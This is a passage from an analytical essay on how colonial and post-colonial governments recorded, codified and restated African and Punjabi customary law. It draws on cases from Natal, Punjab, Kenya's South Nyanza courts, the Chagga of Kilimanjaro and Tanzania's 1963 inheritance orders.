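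The judges did not doubt that people in Estcourt now treated twins this way. The chief had enforced the custom even though it had changed, but the judges rejected it because it had changed. This is a clear case of ossification, but the code was only part of the cause. It gave the judges a fixed principle to compare the new practice with, while the requirement that custom be immemorial kept the practice from qualifying. A court with that requirement could have rejected Kula's claim without a code.

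In cross-examination, Chief Peni conceded that "Shepstone laid down" the rule that all the property in a homestead belonged to its head. McClendon points out the irony that a rule the judges called ancient may have come from a colonial official's decision. Even Kula's side accepted the eldest brother's right in ordinary cases, which is evidence against calling it a colonial fiction. But by 1929 Africans in Natal had lived with the code for about fifty years, so their agreement is not proof of what their grandparents did.

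The result favoured a senior man over a junior one, as Ranger's account would predict. But the chief had sided with the junior man, and white judges overruled the chief. McClendon concludes that chiefs did not act as a bloc with one predictable view of tradition. Only a small share of the court records from this period survives, so nobody can say how often such cases arose.

### Punjab's records of general custom

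Natal's board had relied on white informants. In Punjab, the province in north-west India that Britain annexed in 1849, officials questioned villagers directly and on a far larger scale. They needed to know who held each piece of land in order to tax it. When they assessed a district for revenue, they drew up a statement of rights and usages for each village and a *riwaj-i-am*, or record of general custom, for the main landholding tribes. An officer asked leading men of each tribe a list of questions, such as whether a daughter could inherit when there was no son, and wrote down the answers they approved.

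The Punjab Laws Act of 1872 gave these answers great legal weight. In inheritance, marriage, adoption, gifts and other family matters, it required courts to look first for a custom that applied to the parties and did not offend "justice, equity or good conscience". Where they found none, they were to apply Islamic law to Muslims and Hindu law to Hindus. The preference for local custom over religious texts predated colonial rule. *The Foundations of Modern Legal Structures in India* draws on research showing that the Hindu legal texts recognised the laws of particular regions and that legal practice often did not depend on scripture. But the Act made success in court depend on proving custom, and the government's own files were the easiest proof to find.

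Lawyers and administrators then made this material easier to use. Charles Tupper, a civil servant, published a large compilation, *Punjab Customary Law*, in 1881. W. H. Rattigan, a barrister, arranged the rules in numbered paragraphs in a digest that first appeared in 1880. He had earlier written *Notes on Customary Law as administered in the Courts of the Punjab* with his colleague Boulnois, and its title fits Woodman's idea of lawyers' customary law. Legally, these books and the district records were restatements rather than codes.

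In practice the records became hard to contradict. In 1909 Punjab's Chief Court held that an entry recording a special custom did not shift the burden of proof to the other side if no actual instances supported it. The Privy Council took the opposite view in a judgment reported in 1917. A judge in Lahore later held that an entry could decide a case by itself if nobody rebutted it, even if the officer had noted no instances. A woman who claimed land against an entry therefore had to prove that other families in her tribe had done what she was asking for.

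The recorded rules varied between tribes and districts but were broadly similar. Sons inherited the land. If a man left no sons, his widow usually held his land until she died or remarried, and could sell it only for recognised needs. The land then passed to his male-line relatives. Daughters could generally expect maintenance and a wedding, but close male-line relatives came before them in inheriting ancestral land.

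Muslim daughters were much worse off under recorded custom than under Islamic law, which entitles a daughter to half of a son's share. Many Hindu daughters were also worse off, because the version of Hindu law usual in northern India places the daughter of a sonless man ahead of his brothers and cousins. The effect on widows was more mixed. Under Islamic law, a sonless Muslim widow would own a small fixed share outright. Under custom, she held all her husband's land but could not freely sell it or leave it to anyone, so which she preferred may well have depended on whether his brothers left her alone.

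These comparisons are between official laws, so they do not show that Muslim farming families gave land to their daughters before the British came. Many probably did not, and officials may have recorded the exclusion of daughters accurately. But recording it changed a daughter's position, because her uncles could now enforce her exclusion with a court order.

In "Remaking Custom" (1996), the historian Neeladri Bhattacharya examined these enquiries and argued that officials who set out to find custom also helped to make it. Shadle cites the essay for the further point that the British in India recorded "ancient" local law while worrying that recording it might interfere with its continuing change. They revised many of the Punjab records when they reassessed a district's land revenue, so the records were less fixed than Natal's code. But revision did not end capture, because officials went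 back to the same kind of men.

Indian judges eventually acknowledged this. They held that an entry harming women's rights created only a weak presumption, which a few contrary instances could rebut, because women had had no opportunity to appear before the revenue officers. India's Supreme Court endorsed this reasoning in 1955. These rulings are some of the strongest evidence of bias in any of the three cases, since they come from courts that had relied on the records for decades. Legislatures made the larger changes. West Punjab, by then part of Pakistan, extended Islamic inheritance to farmland in 1948, and India's Hindu Succession Act of 1956 made daughters heirs alongside sons.

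### What husbands in central Africa said about the past

Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland, now Zambia and Malawi, had no equivalent of the Natal code. Officials there wrote down statements of custom from chiefs and elders, many of which ended up in district files or anthropological journals. In *Law, Custom and Social Order* (1985), the legal historian Martin Chanock argued that the customary law of these territories was largely a product of the colonial period, and that African men and British officials both helped shape it.

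His account of adultery is the best-known part. Early in colonial rule, officials and missionaries tended to see African women as victims of tyrannical husbands, and they sometimes helped women who wanted to leave. Meanwhile, young men went away to work in mines and on farms, often for months or years, and earned money that their elders did not control. Some of the wives who stayed behind took lovers, left their husbands or moved to the towns. Senior men complained that marriage was collapsing and blamed British leniency. They told officials that in the old days a husband could have had an adulterer killed or mutilated.

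Officials were by then worried about disorder too, and the men's accounts of harsh old punishments for adultery persuaded them. They would not allow mutilation, but they accepted that adultery was a serious customary offence and that their own penalties had been too mild. Native courts could then fine or imprison people for it. On Chanock's reading, the men who gave these accounts wanted help in controlling wives and young men in the present, and officials treated that demand as a description of the past.

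According to Shadle, early officials heard many statements of custom, often contradictory, and picked out what they took to be the fundamental rules. Europeans could then apply these strictly in later cases. Shadle stresses that Chanock did not call this codification. Chanock kept that word for writing customary law into a legal code, which administrators were ready to accept only later and which Kenyan officials mostly refused to do. So on Chanock's evidence, custom could become fixed without anyone enacting it.

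McClendon sees a similar sequence in Natal, where officials who had once wanted to free African women later relied on chiefs and older men to keep the countryside stable. Natal, unlike the central African territories, had a code. If the law came to favour senior men in both places, their alliance with the government probably contributed more to that change than how custom was recorded.

Chanock's evidence that colonial records favoured the men who described the custom is strong, since those men stood to gain from it and the women and young men it restrained had much less access to officials. His evidence that the men invented the custom is less conclusive. People with a motive to describe the past in their own favour can still be telling the truth, and some powerful husbands may well have killed their wives' lovers. But officials had no way of knowing whether this had been the normal response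 or a notorious exception, or how often families had settled for compensation instead. Basing a regular offence on the harshest remembered response could distort the custom even if every story was true.

Shadle reports that Chanock himself warned against treating the customary law in colonial writings as a true account of precolonial law or as evidence of how African court elders decided cases. The second warning limits how much harm one can infer from statements of the rules alone, because a court that announced a severe rule may have applied it leniently.

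### Chiefs with the state behind them

Ranger and Chanock were mainly interested in where the content of custom came from. Mamdani's *Citizen and Subject* (1996) puts more weight on who enforced it. In his account, colonial governments equated the customary with the tribal, so that each tribe supposedly had its own law. They extended custom to cover access to land, which made it very hard for a peasant to live outside it. They also let Native Authorities, the local administrations under chiefs, define and enforce custom with the backing of the central state's armed force.

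A chief in this system could make a rule, judge people under it and carry out the punishment. Mamdani calls this arrangement "decentralized despotism". He explains that Britain banned the use of force in its colonies after the First World War, but the ban usually applied to the central state and European officials, not to Native Authorities. The government therefore preferred to act through chiefs when it needed to compel peasants to carry out a development scheme. Force counted as legitimate if it was customary, and whatever a customary authority ordered counted as customary.

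Swaziland is one of Mamdani's examples of how chiefs acquired these powers. A 1944 proclamation allowed the British high commissioner to appoint and depose every chief, including the paramount chief. A 1950 proclamation recognised the Swazi king as the sole authority for 29 kinds of order that customary courts could enforce, and allowed him and his chiefs to make their own rules as long as these did not conflict with existing law. Neither proclamation required anyone to write down Swazi custom.

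Mamdani's argument therefore does not fit well with the claim that writing custom down did the damage. If a chief controls the police and the land, few people will contradict his version of an unwritten custom, and written limits on his power could protect them. In 1937, Southern Rhodesia passed a law that defined the judicial powers of chiefs and headmen and allowed only those with a government warrant to use them. A similar reform followed in Botswana a year later. Mamdani attributes both to popular protest against chiefs who had abused their authority.

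Mamdani's argument does support Ranger on the loss of variety and the treatment of outsiders. Before colonial rule, he says, chiefs generally welcomed strangers, because more people meant a larger following. Once each area had an official tribe with an official law, differences within the tribe tended to be flattened, and neighbours from elsewhere became a source of tension. Mamdani also reports that rural movements resisted by appealing to older and more popular ideas of custom to limit what chiefs could do.

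Chiefs in Natal were not always in charge. In the twins' case, the judges above Chief Peni overruled him. In 1945 the government had three white officials advise it on who should succeed Solomon. He was the heir to the Zulu kings, but the government had recognised him only as chief of one group, the Usuthu. The dispute began when a young man called Cyprian found that a Zulu school textbook named him as heir. Costa reports that Cyprian told one of Solomon's trusted officials he had been "nominated by books". The regent, Mshiyeni, was furious that an author he had never seen should interfere in the royal family's affairs.

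### How far each claim holds

Invention is the hardest of the three claims to establish, and southern Africa has no calm precolonial period to use as a baseline. McClendon notes that trade, warfare and the rise of the Zulu kingdom had disrupted family and political life well before Britain took Natal. Connor's simplified homestead and the single Zulu law are good evidence that colonial officials built something new, though partly from existing practices. The word "invention" also suggests that Europeans acted alone, whereas Costa, reviewing the scholarship, describes customary law as the outcome of dealings between colonial administrations and African elites. Ranger himself later moved away from the word.

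The evidence that codification froze custom is good for Natal and thinner elsewhere. In Kula's case, judges rejected a change that the local community had accepted, and women remained legal minors for life in Natal after this had stopped being the rule in other provinces. Showing that custom froze in Punjab would require cases in which a tribe had clearly begun to let daughters inherit and the courts still followed the old entry. The burden of proof made such cases likely, but we can't infer from it how many there were.

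The view that colonial records tilted custom in favour of particular groups has the widest support, though the groups differed. Natal's code favoured homestead heads, Punjab's records favoured a dead man's male relatives, and the adultery rules of central Africa favoured absent husbands. Chiefs gained most where the state gave them courts and coercive power. Later evidence from South Africa fits this pattern. *The Consequences of the Statutory Regulation of Customary Law* (Osman 2019) describes magistrates making male primogeniture more rigid and losing sight of the heir's duty to support the family. Women lost in most of these cases, but Natal's cap on bridewealth and its requirement of a bride's consent are exceptions.

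There appear to be no quantitative studies of the long-run effects, such as comparisons of women's landholding today in places where officials recorded custom differently. The few figures in the literature cannot fill this gap. Lupton reports that births outside marriage among Africans rose from 36% in 1964 to 58% in 1974, and names women's difficulty in finding a guardian to consent to their marriage as an important cause. But the consent requirement had been in force since the nineteenth century, so it cannot by itself explain a sharp rise over ten years. Punjab would be the best place to study long-run effects, because its officials put similar questions to many tribes, district by district, and did not always get the same answer about daughters.

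## Was recorded customary law as rigid in practice as it looked on paper?

Kula Mazibuko lost his twin's cattle because white judges reviewed a chief's decision against a code. Kenya had no code, and British officials there saw very few of the disputes that native courts decided, so what elders told officials about custom might have had little effect on how elders ruled in court. Shadle could check this for South Nyanza, a district in western Kenya, because he had both elders' statements to officials about custom and transcripts of cases that elders decided.

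### Why officials in Kenya opposed a code

Shadle reports that officials in Kenya argued about the use of customary law from at least the 1920s, and most intensely in the 1940s and 1950s. Most opposed codification, saying repeatedly that a code would crystallise custom, which they expected to change along with African society. Natal had capped bridewealth, but a meeting of Kenya's provincial commissioners rejected even a law on that one custom because they thought legislation would make it harder for the custom to die out.

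Officials also wanted to direct how custom changed. S. H. Fazan, a district commissioner, predicted in a memorandum that individualism would eventually overcome the communal spirit of custom. Until then, he wrote, officials would decide "where to protect the tribal custom and where to let it down gently". A code like Natal's would have restricted him as well as the elders. He had studied that code and noted that its review board had never managed to enact an amendment.

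Officials also wanted to keep judges out of the native courts. District officers supervised these courts and heard appeals from them, and they suspected the judiciary of wanting to take over. A judge could have learned a code from a book, but as long as custom stayed unwritten, district officers could say that only people with long experience of a tribe knew its law. A member of the colony's legislature asked when the judiciary would take charge of these courts. One official drafted a reply saying that nobody could expect judges to hear such cases while custom remained uncodified, but the minister gave a more tactful answer.

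Some judges saw the weakness of the argument. When the government considered sending final appeals to the governor instead of the Supreme Court, Chief Justice Barth pointed out that a governor might never have served in Africa before. But the officers largely won. From 1951 the final court for African litigants was a Court of Review, on which the chief justice or his nominee sat with two administrators.

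In most of the correspondence Shadle found, officials opposed a code and expected to lose control over Africans if custom was written down, although historians have often assumed that writing it down gave officials more control. Much of this correspondence is between officials, which makes it good evidence of their motives. One exception was W. M. Hale, a district commissioner in Rift Valley province, who was attracted to Natal's code because he thought Africans were forgetting their own laws.

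### What the law panels wrote down

Kenya's government eventually collected statements of custom. Arthur Phillips, a government lawyer who investigated the native courts in the 1940s, wanted the law they applied to be more certain and proposed local panels to advise on it. The Chief Native Commissioner agreed reluctantly, after repeating his warning about codification. Districts set up these law panels only some years later because of wartime staff shortages. The members included chiefs and court elders, African ministers of religion, younger "progressive" men and occasionally a woman.

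The government did not intend the panels' minutes to bind the courts. A district officer called Andere, who had become secretary of the panel in North Nyanza, wrote to the anthropologist Audrey Richards to ask what he should do. She was shocked that the government had given an untrained man the job and complained to the official in charge of native courts. The official replied that even if Andere made mistakes, "no great harm will be done", because the courts did not have to follow the panels.

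The panels could easily make mistakes. They met rarely and discussed whatever was worrying officials at the time, so a meeting on divorce might be followed by one on land or oaths. The European chairman often opened a meeting and then left. Eugene Cotran, who sat with panels in the early 1960s, complained that even the best panels had only "a lot of minutes here and there".

### Elders on the panel and elders in court

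The South Nyanza panel had separate sections for the district's two main peoples, the Luo and the Gusii. Both sections disapproved of divorce. The Luo members conceded that a wife might have a strong enough reason to divorce if her husband forced her to sleep with other men. The Gusii members noted only that this was taboo, and that the wife would need a cleansing ceremony before she slept with her husband again.

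Panel members often served as court elders too, but the courts were much readier than the panels to end a marriage. In a 1956 study that Shadle uses for comparison, Oliver Knowles, the officer in charge of courts in the district, found that slightly over half of divorce petitions succeeded in Gusii courts and three-quarters in Luo courts. Knowles thought the panels had kept closer to tradition than the courts had. His figures don't show how easily an unhappy wife could leave her husband, since women with weak cases may never have gone to court. But someone who read only the panels' minutes would have expected most petitions to fail.

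Gusii courts also heard criminal charges of adultery, which in practice meant living with another man's wife. Only the man could be charged. When the panel discussed the offence, it listed two defences, the husband's consent and the accused's payment of bridewealth to the woman's parents. It also accepted ignorance of the woman's marriage as an extenuating circumstance. Many of the several hundred cases Shadle read were simple. The elders convicted if witnesses confirmed that the husband had paid bridewealth and that his wife was living with the accused.

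A man called Ondieki brought a harder case. He had given bridewealth for his wife, Kemunto, who now lived with the accused, and nobody disputed either fact. The accused had no defence under the panel's list. But Kemunto told the court that Ondieki had beaten her, called her barren and chased her out of their home, then hadn't come looking for her for seven years. The elders dismissed the case because Ondieki had driven her away and never gone after her. They returned Kemunto to the man they called her second husband, and said he would pay bridewealth "when he wishes".

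In a similar case, two elders named Mariga and Onchara acquitted a man who had admitted the offence, because the woman had already lived with him for three years. Shadle infers from such judgments that the elders expected a husband to go after a runaway wife and bring her home within about a year. The panel had not recorded this duty, even though Mariga was a member. Like the Tswana whom Comaroff and Roberts studied, Mariga may have applied a norm in hearings that he would not have thought to mention when asked for the rule.

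The minutes were therefore distorted, at least on adultery. It is less clear how far elders knowingly disregarded them. In one case, a husband had called his wife barren after three childless years, and she had since become pregnant by the accused. The elders acquitted the accused because she had gone to his home of her own accord. Less than two years later, the panel specifically noted that a wife's consent was no defence. Shadle rightly treats this as a conflict between the panel and the courts, but the elders could not have disregarded a statement the panel had not yet made. Some panel members may have wanted to correct decisions like this one.

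There is better evidence that the text had little influence. For years, Gusii courts decided adultery cases without mentioning the panel's minutes. Two former court elders interviewed for Shadle's study supported his conclusion that the courts did not act on the minutes. District officers were supposed to review every case, but they left no more than a scribbled initial in all but a handful of the files he examined. An elder who departed from the minutes therefore had little reason to expect anyone to object.

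### When the written rule was kinder

Kemunto's success was not typical. Shadle cautions that elders generally helped husbands get their wives back. They usually convicted the accused even when the wife had clearly gone to him willingly, so the acquittal of the man whose lover had become pregnant was unusual. Flexible custom let a woman argue her case, but the men who heard her tended to agree with her husband.

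On forced marriage, the panel's written statement favoured women more than the courts did. The panel recorded in one of its minutes that a union without consent was not a true marriage. Yet when a woman told a court that she had left her husband because her family had forced her to marry him, the elders usually paid little attention. If they had treated the minute as binding, some of these women would have won.

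*Bridewealth and Female Consent* (Shadle 2003) describes the wider conflict over marriage that gave rise to such complaints. Many young Gusii couples could not afford bridewealth, so they eloped. Some fathers forced their daughters to marry men rich enough to give cattle, and many of those daughters ran off with men they preferred. Hundreds of these disputes reached the courts. The elders usually sided with fathers and husbands, though they gave a woman's consent some weight.

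The same courts treated women who reported rape quite differently. According to *Rape in the Courts of Gusiiland, Kenya, 1940s–1960s* (Shadle, 2008), elders punished rapists severely and did not demand the extensive evidence that British courts in Kenya commonly required. If a man admitted having sex with the woman but said she had consented, he had to prove it. Elders therefore sometimes used their discretion in women's favour, though they seem to have been much more willing to protect a woman from assault than to let her choose her husband.

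### An offence that officials knew was new

Adultery had been a crime in Kenya under the Indian Penal Code, which the colony replaced in 1930. Officials in Nyanza, the province that included the Gusii and Luo areas, wanted adultery to remain a crime. They argued that criminal penalties would hold society together and stop angry husbands from becoming violent. Shadle found that they never argued that custom had treated adultery as a crime.

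Later, the official overseeing native courts noticed that sentences for adultery varied and asked the local district commissioner whether there was a standard punishment. The commissioner replied that none of the district's four peoples had one. He explained that elders had started punishing adulterers because they could no longer enforce the old taboos or insist on cleansing ceremonies, and he believed the public supported the elders. Even so, Gusii courts charged people with "Adultery contra native law and custom".

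According to Chanock, husbands in Northern Rhodesia won a similar power by telling officials about harsh punishments in the past. The Kenyan officials gave husbands in Kenya that power without any such story, and codification played no part in either case. Chanock could still be right about Northern Rhodesia, but the Kenyan case shows that officials who regarded custom as changeable could be as useful to husbands as officials who believed it was ancient.

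Kenyan officials often looked to public opinion to learn what custom currently required. They didn't specify whose opinion counted, and Shadle guesses that they meant men's, perhaps senior men's. One district commissioner, though, thought real public opinion might form at Kisii market, where men and women of all ages met. Shadle also notes that public meetings gave less powerful people a chance to offer their own versions of custom. He uses this to dispute Mamdani's claim that people who disagreed with the chiefs' version had no such chance. But he does not show how often women or young men changed anyone's mind at these meetings.

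Custom could also harden without a panel or a code. Shadle cites the anthropologists Philip and Iona Mayer, who lived among the Gusii, read hundreds of court files and sat in on elders' debates. They argued that the Gusii had no real land law while land was plentiful. Once it became scarce, elders handled some land disputes with rules borrowed from bridewealth cases. Native courts then applied these rules more consistently, and British magistrates who heard appeals avoided deliberately changing them. The Mayers concluded that a common law of land had begun to crystallise. Here flexible norms became firmer rules mainly through the decisions of Gusii elders in one case after another.

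### Custom on Kilimanjaro

In 1968 the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore went to study the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. Antony Allott, the British jurist who favoured written statements of custom, hoped she would compile lists of rules for a future code. She chose to study how people used the rules instead, and in 1986 published *Social Facts and Fabrications*, a history of a hundred years of Chagga law.

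In *Customary Law in One Area of 20th Century Africa*, Moore (2015) recalls that farmers and magistrates told her custom was what it had always been. She could test this against the German missionary Bruno Gutmann's 1926 account of Chagga law. According to Gutmann, a father planted bananas on a new plot for his eldest son and left his own plot to the youngest. Any sons in between had to fend for themselves.

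This worked only while there was unclaimed land. The Chagga had begun growing coffee for sale under German rule, and their population rose steeply. By the 1930s land was becoming scarce. Families divided their plots repeatedly, until many were too small to support a household and younger people looked for work elsewhere. When Moore asked more detailed questions, she found that the people who had told her nothing had changed knew all this. A recorder who accepted their first answer would have written down a custom that those people knew was out of date.

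Gutmann's book is a useful baseline, though not a precolonial one, because it appeared thirty years after Germany formally took over the area. It also shows that a practice can keep changing for decades after it is written down, since the Chagga did not need a court's permission to divide their land differently.

Moore collected the records of hundreds of lawsuits and found that only a small percentage directly concerned customary law. Relatives and neighbours settled most such questions themselves. A few days after a man died, for example, they met with his creditors to confirm who would receive his property and to hear any claims against it. At one of these meetings in 1993, a grandmother asked for a goat for raising the dead man's daughter. Everyone agreed she was owed it, and his heirs were to pay her its value in cash. People had strong reasons to honour such debts. Their neighbours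 knew who owed what, and many believed that an angry creditor could bring witchcraft or the ancestors' anger on a debtor's family.

Moore calls a group like this a "semi-autonomous social field", which can make rules and press its members to obey them, although outside authorities can also intervene. The idea helps explain why rigid official law may leave much of living customary law unchanged. Families who expect to settle a matter among themselves and remain neighbours have little reason to bargain with a court's rule in mind.

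State institutions sometimes relied on kinship groups. In a 1967 case, an old widow's house burned down while her youngest son, who stood to inherit her land, was working in Mombasa. Although Tanzania's ruling party wanted its own ten-household units to replace kinship groups, the local official told the widow's representative to call a meeting of her son's male-line relatives. The relatives chose one of their number, Damiani, to look after her. When the son came home and refused to repay him, Damiani sued and recovered everything he had spent. The local court enforced an heir's duty to provide care, which South African magistrates had tended to overlook when they applied the rule that the eldest son inherits.

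Another of Moore's cases is less reassuring. In the mid-1970s the government threatened to confiscate land from anyone who held more than they could farm. A prosperous former agricultural officer, who had bought plots in several districts, gave a banana grove to a poor widow and "adopted" her two daughters. This made him look like a good socialist. He also expected to get the grove back eventually, perhaps under a government with a different land policy, because under Chagga custom the widow could hold it only for her lifetime and her daughters could not inherit it.

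The rule he used was completely inflexible. He benefited because he could acquire land through the market and then rely on custom to keep it. A wealthy man with experience of government can do this much more easily than a widow who needs somewhere to grow bananas. Land shortage had changed how Chagga fathers provided for their sons, but in this case custom still kept daughters from inheriting.

### How the argument about invention changed

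Evidence that officials in Kenya opposed codification may not count against Chanock, because he argues that custom in central Africa hardened without a formal code. Shadle uses the court transcripts to answer a broader claim by other historians that collecting custom and writing it down turned it into fixed rules.

The transcripts are persuasive evidence against that broader claim, at least for South Nyanza. But they come from courts where African elders decided the cases, and from a later period than the events Chanock described in Northern Rhodesia. Statements of custom probably mattered more when a British official heard the case, because he had no experience of his own to weigh against them. Chanock and Shadle could both be right about the courts they studied.

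Ranger revised his own argument in *The Invention of Tradition Revisited* (1993). He now thought "invention" made the process sound too sudden and gave Africans too small a part in it. A colonial officer might invent a ceremony for a particular occasion, but many people developed customary law over a long time, so he preferred to say that they had "imagined" it. This fits the Kenyan evidence better, because the elders who punished adultery were responding to a problem they saw, and neither they nor the officials settled the matter all at once.

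The historian Thomas Spear went further in *Neo-Traditionalism and the Limits of Invention in British Colonial Africa* (2003), a survey of the research that followed Ranger's first essay. He argued that historians had often overstated the power of colonial governments to manipulate African institutions. The British depended on chiefs whom people regarded as legitimate. To keep that legitimacy, a chief had to look after the community's well-being, so he could not announce just any custom that suited him or his superiors. Spear saw tradition as a continuing argument in which people reinterpreted the past in light of the present.

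The strength of this limit must have depended on what else kept a chief in office. A chief of the kind Mamdani described, backed by the state's force, still needed some cooperation from his people, but he could stay in office despite considerable disagreement about custom.

Sara Berry's *No Condition Is Permanent* (1993), a study of farming in four African countries, offers a way to combine these views. Berry argued that debates over custom continued under colonial governments, but on terms those governments set. Shadle thinks those terms may have been loose in Kenya. Kemunto's case suggests what they were like, since she could use her husband's neglect to defeat his claim, but the elders still expected her new partner to pay bridewealth.

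Berry also pointed out that keeping custom open to argument placed a burden on people. When their access to land depended on their standing in a family or community, they had to spend time and money on the relationships that would support their claims. A poor litigant is free to argue about an unwritten rule, but a richer opponent can usually bring more people to the hearing who owe him something. Shadle sees both possibilities in Kenya, where women, young men and the poor could challenge the dominant version of a custom, while senior men could keep adjusting it to meet each new challenge.

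Natal and South Nyanza differed largely because Natal's judges enforced the code against chiefs, whereas elders in South Nyanza could leave the panel's minutes unread, usually without consequence. But a record can gain influence long after it is made. In the early 1960s Cotran consulted the old minutes while preparing a restatement of Kenyan customary law, which courts eventually treated much like a code. If the restatement omitted a duty like the one Ondieki had neglected, a woman in Kemunto's position would have had a much harder time.

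## Did later codes, restatements and precedents avoid the colonial faults?

By the early 1960s, the people recording African custom knew the main objections to doing so. Antony Allott had conceded in 1957 that writing customary law down would change its character, even if the text was only a guide. Natal's board had relied on white informants, and its text had become binding, so later projects had two obvious faults to avoid. The new government of Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, had representatives of the country's peoples agree on the rules before it enacted them. Allott's London project produced guides that courts could depart from. In Ghana and Nigeria, custom continued to enter official law mainly through court judgments.

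### One code for Tanzania

Tanzania took its method of codification from Hans Cory, an anthropologist who had worked for the colonial administration. As Verhelst describes it, Cory first recorded the law of the Sukuma, then that of other large peoples, changing rules where he could to bring them closer together. He then produced a single draft of personal law for the western half of the territory, which the peoples there accepted with minor variations. Julius Nyerere, who led the country to independence in 1961, called codification a cornerstone of building a modern nation, and the government extended Cory's approach to the whole country.

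District councils chose representatives of each tribal group, who discussed one topic at a time. They settled their differences, dropped rules they thought out of date and wrote new ones for new conditions. When the groups in a region had agreed on a text, a panel of experts made suggestions. Most of the experts were members of the National Assembly, and Verhelst doubted that many knew much about custom. The district council then ratified the text, and the government published it in Swahili under a declaration order, which made it binding.

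The drafters openly meant to reform custom as well as record it, so a difference between the code and what people did in 1963 is not necessarily a mistake. But because of such differences, a family could follow its own custom and still lose in court. The inheritance rules, for instance, pass property through the male line, so they cannot have recorded the custom of peoples who trace descent through women.

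Ubink describes the result as the adoption of one set of customary laws to the exclusion of others, and says that the excluded groups mostly went on quietly applying their own. Her evidence for this is thin. She cites a 1962 article by Eugene Cotran, which predates the orders, and two essays about codification in Nigeria. But the claim is plausible, because Moore found that Chagga relatives and neighbours settled most questions of custom without a court. A group can ignore a code in this way until one of its members sees something to gain by suing.

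### Two widows in Shinyanga

Many of the inheritance rules appear in *Communication No. 48/2013* (2015), a decision by the CEDAW Committee, which monitors the UN convention on discrimination against women. The rules are unusually exact and rank a man's children in three degrees: the eldest son, the other sons and the daughters. A worked example divides 24 cattle among six children. The eldest son, who is 23, receives nine, and his brothers receive five and four. His sisters receive three, two and one, although the eldest sister, at 25, is older than all her brothers.

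A widow has no share if her husband left relatives in his clan. Her children are supposed to care for her as she cared for them, and the heir is responsible for looking after her. The drafters therefore included the heir's duties, which the district officer forgot in Diala and Kangwa's imagined conversation.

The complaint came from two tailors, whom the committee calls E.S. and S.C. When E.S.'s husband died in 1999, she had three children, aged nine, seven and four. Her brother-in-law ordered her out of the house the couple had acquired together. She asked the primary court in Shinyanga, in the north-west, to make her administrator of the estate. The court appointed the brother-in-law instead, as the code required, and he rented out the property for his own profit. S.C. was pregnant when her husband died in 2000. Her in-laws made her leave the house he had built and decided to sell the car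 the couple had bought together. Neither woman received any support from her husband's family.

E.S. was in her late twenties and her eldest child was nine, so she could not rely on her children's care as an old widow with grown sons might. The code also required her husband's family to support her, but this did not help her because nobody enforced it.

E.S.'s in-laws also relied on Sukuma custom, so the case does not prove that the code misdescribed it. The best evidence that the code had fallen behind practice came from the government. In 2005 the two women asked the High Court to strike down the inheritance rules as unconstitutional. The Attorney General replied that they should have brought an ordinary civil claim against the administrators. The Attorney General argued that restrictions on women inheriting property that a man had acquired himself were breaking down, and that courts were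 becoming sympathetic to relatives who had been shut out. The women answered that customary law was what prevented them from inheriting equally. The claim that the restrictions were breaking down helped the Attorney General's case, and the High Court did not rule on it, but if it was true, the code had ossified while practice changed.

In 2006 the High Court agreed that the rules were "discriminatory in more ways than one" but refused to overturn them. It said that judges could not change custom by pronouncement, and that trying would open a "Pandora's box" of challenges to the customs of some 120 tribes. This reasoning is odd, because the women were challenging a government order, which a court can strike down without telling villages how to divide inherited property. Codification had given the rules the force of legislation, yet the judges still deferred to them as custom. The High Court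 had been bolder in an earlier case, *Ephrahim v Pastory*, when it held that the customary bar on women selling inherited land was unconstitutional (UN Women, 2024).

The High Court recommended that district councils amend the rules instead. Under Tanzanian law, a council may propose a change in custom to the responsible minister. In the 1960s Verhelst had described the procedure for amending the orders as flexible, and the planners had seen the code as a continuing experiment. But by the time of the complaint the code was in force in 30 districts, and Shinyanga alone had seven councils, whose members were mostly men. The women objected that the court was sending them back to the same kind of body that had made the rules. Easy amendment does little to undo capture when men dominate both the drafting and the amending of a text.

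The Court of Appeal took four years to hear the women's appeal and then dismissed it because the High Court's order carried two different dates. The women asked repeatedly for a corrected order but never got one. They complained to the UN's CEDAW Committee in 2012, and Tanzania did not respond despite three reminders, so the facts of the case are the women's own account. In March 2015 the committee found that Tanzania had violated their rights and recommended that the government compensate them and repeal or amend the discriminatory rules.

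The orders appear to have survived. In 2016 the CEDAW Committee criticised them again and noted that the government had put most legislative reviews on hold until it finished reviewing the constitution. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Council's review of Tanzania produced a recommendation to revoke them. In 2024 UN Women treated them as current law and called for their repeal, and Rights and Resources Initiative (2025), a land-rights coalition, lists two of the 1963 orders among Tanzania's legislation. The government changed the procedure for estates in primary courts through *The Primary Courts (Administration of Estates) (Amendment) Rules, 2025*, which provide for a special bank account to hold an estate's money. The account might make it harder for an administrator to pocket the rent, but it does not give a widow a share of the estate.

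The government delayed even though it had described customary inheritance as discriminatory in reports to the UN committee in 1988, 1997 and 2007. It also had an alternative in Tanzania's succession act, which is based on English law and under which men and women of the same relationship to the deceased inherit equally. The act mostly applies to Europeans. Ezer argues in *Inheritance Law in Tanzania* that the rules for choosing between the country's inheritance systems place most people under discriminatory ones.

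Parliament has sometimes overridden rules in the code without amending the code itself. Under one of the 1963 rules, a farmer's wife who divorces receives only a quarter of that year's crops. UN Women explains that the Law of Marriage Act of 1971 displaced this rule by providing for the division of property that a couple had built up together. More than fifty years after the Act, UN Women still thought courts needed to be told that the rule had been displaced.

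Legislation can move faster than this. By 1964 Malawi had replaced its succession law with a statute that gave widows and children fair shares of an estate and left only a minor part to custom. Verhelst warns that rural people often accepted changes made by their own legislature no more readily than changes the colonial government had imposed. But a widow in Malawi could at least cite the statute in court, unlike a widow in Tanzania, where the code supported her brother-in-law.

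### The London restatements

The School of Oriental and African Studies in London received a grant in 1959 to restate customary law across 16 countries in English-speaking Africa. The project followed the model of the American Law Institute's restatements, which summarise American law for judges without binding them. Tuori (2010), in *Legal Pluralism and Modernization*, reconstructed the project's history from its archive. According to minutes from 1965, the aim was to "record the law as currently applied", even where that differed from tradition. This was a sensible correction to the colonial habit of asking what people had done in the distant past.

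Cotran did the Kenyan work. He began with criminal law and recommended that the penal code retain ten customary offences. His two volumes on marriage, divorce and succession followed in 1968 and 1969. He left out land because land registration had almost eliminated customary land law in large parts of the country. Tanzania wanted one law for everyone, but Kenya planned to record each people's law separately, so the panels for these volumes represented ethnic groups instead of administrative districts.

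For criminal offences, the project drafted statements in London from existing material, and Cotran took them to panels in each district. Across the wider project, panels usually included African court judges, chiefs, elders, younger educated people and, where possible, women. Officials then circulated detailed drafts to judges, administrators and councillors who had not sat on the panels. In Kenya the councils made few changes.

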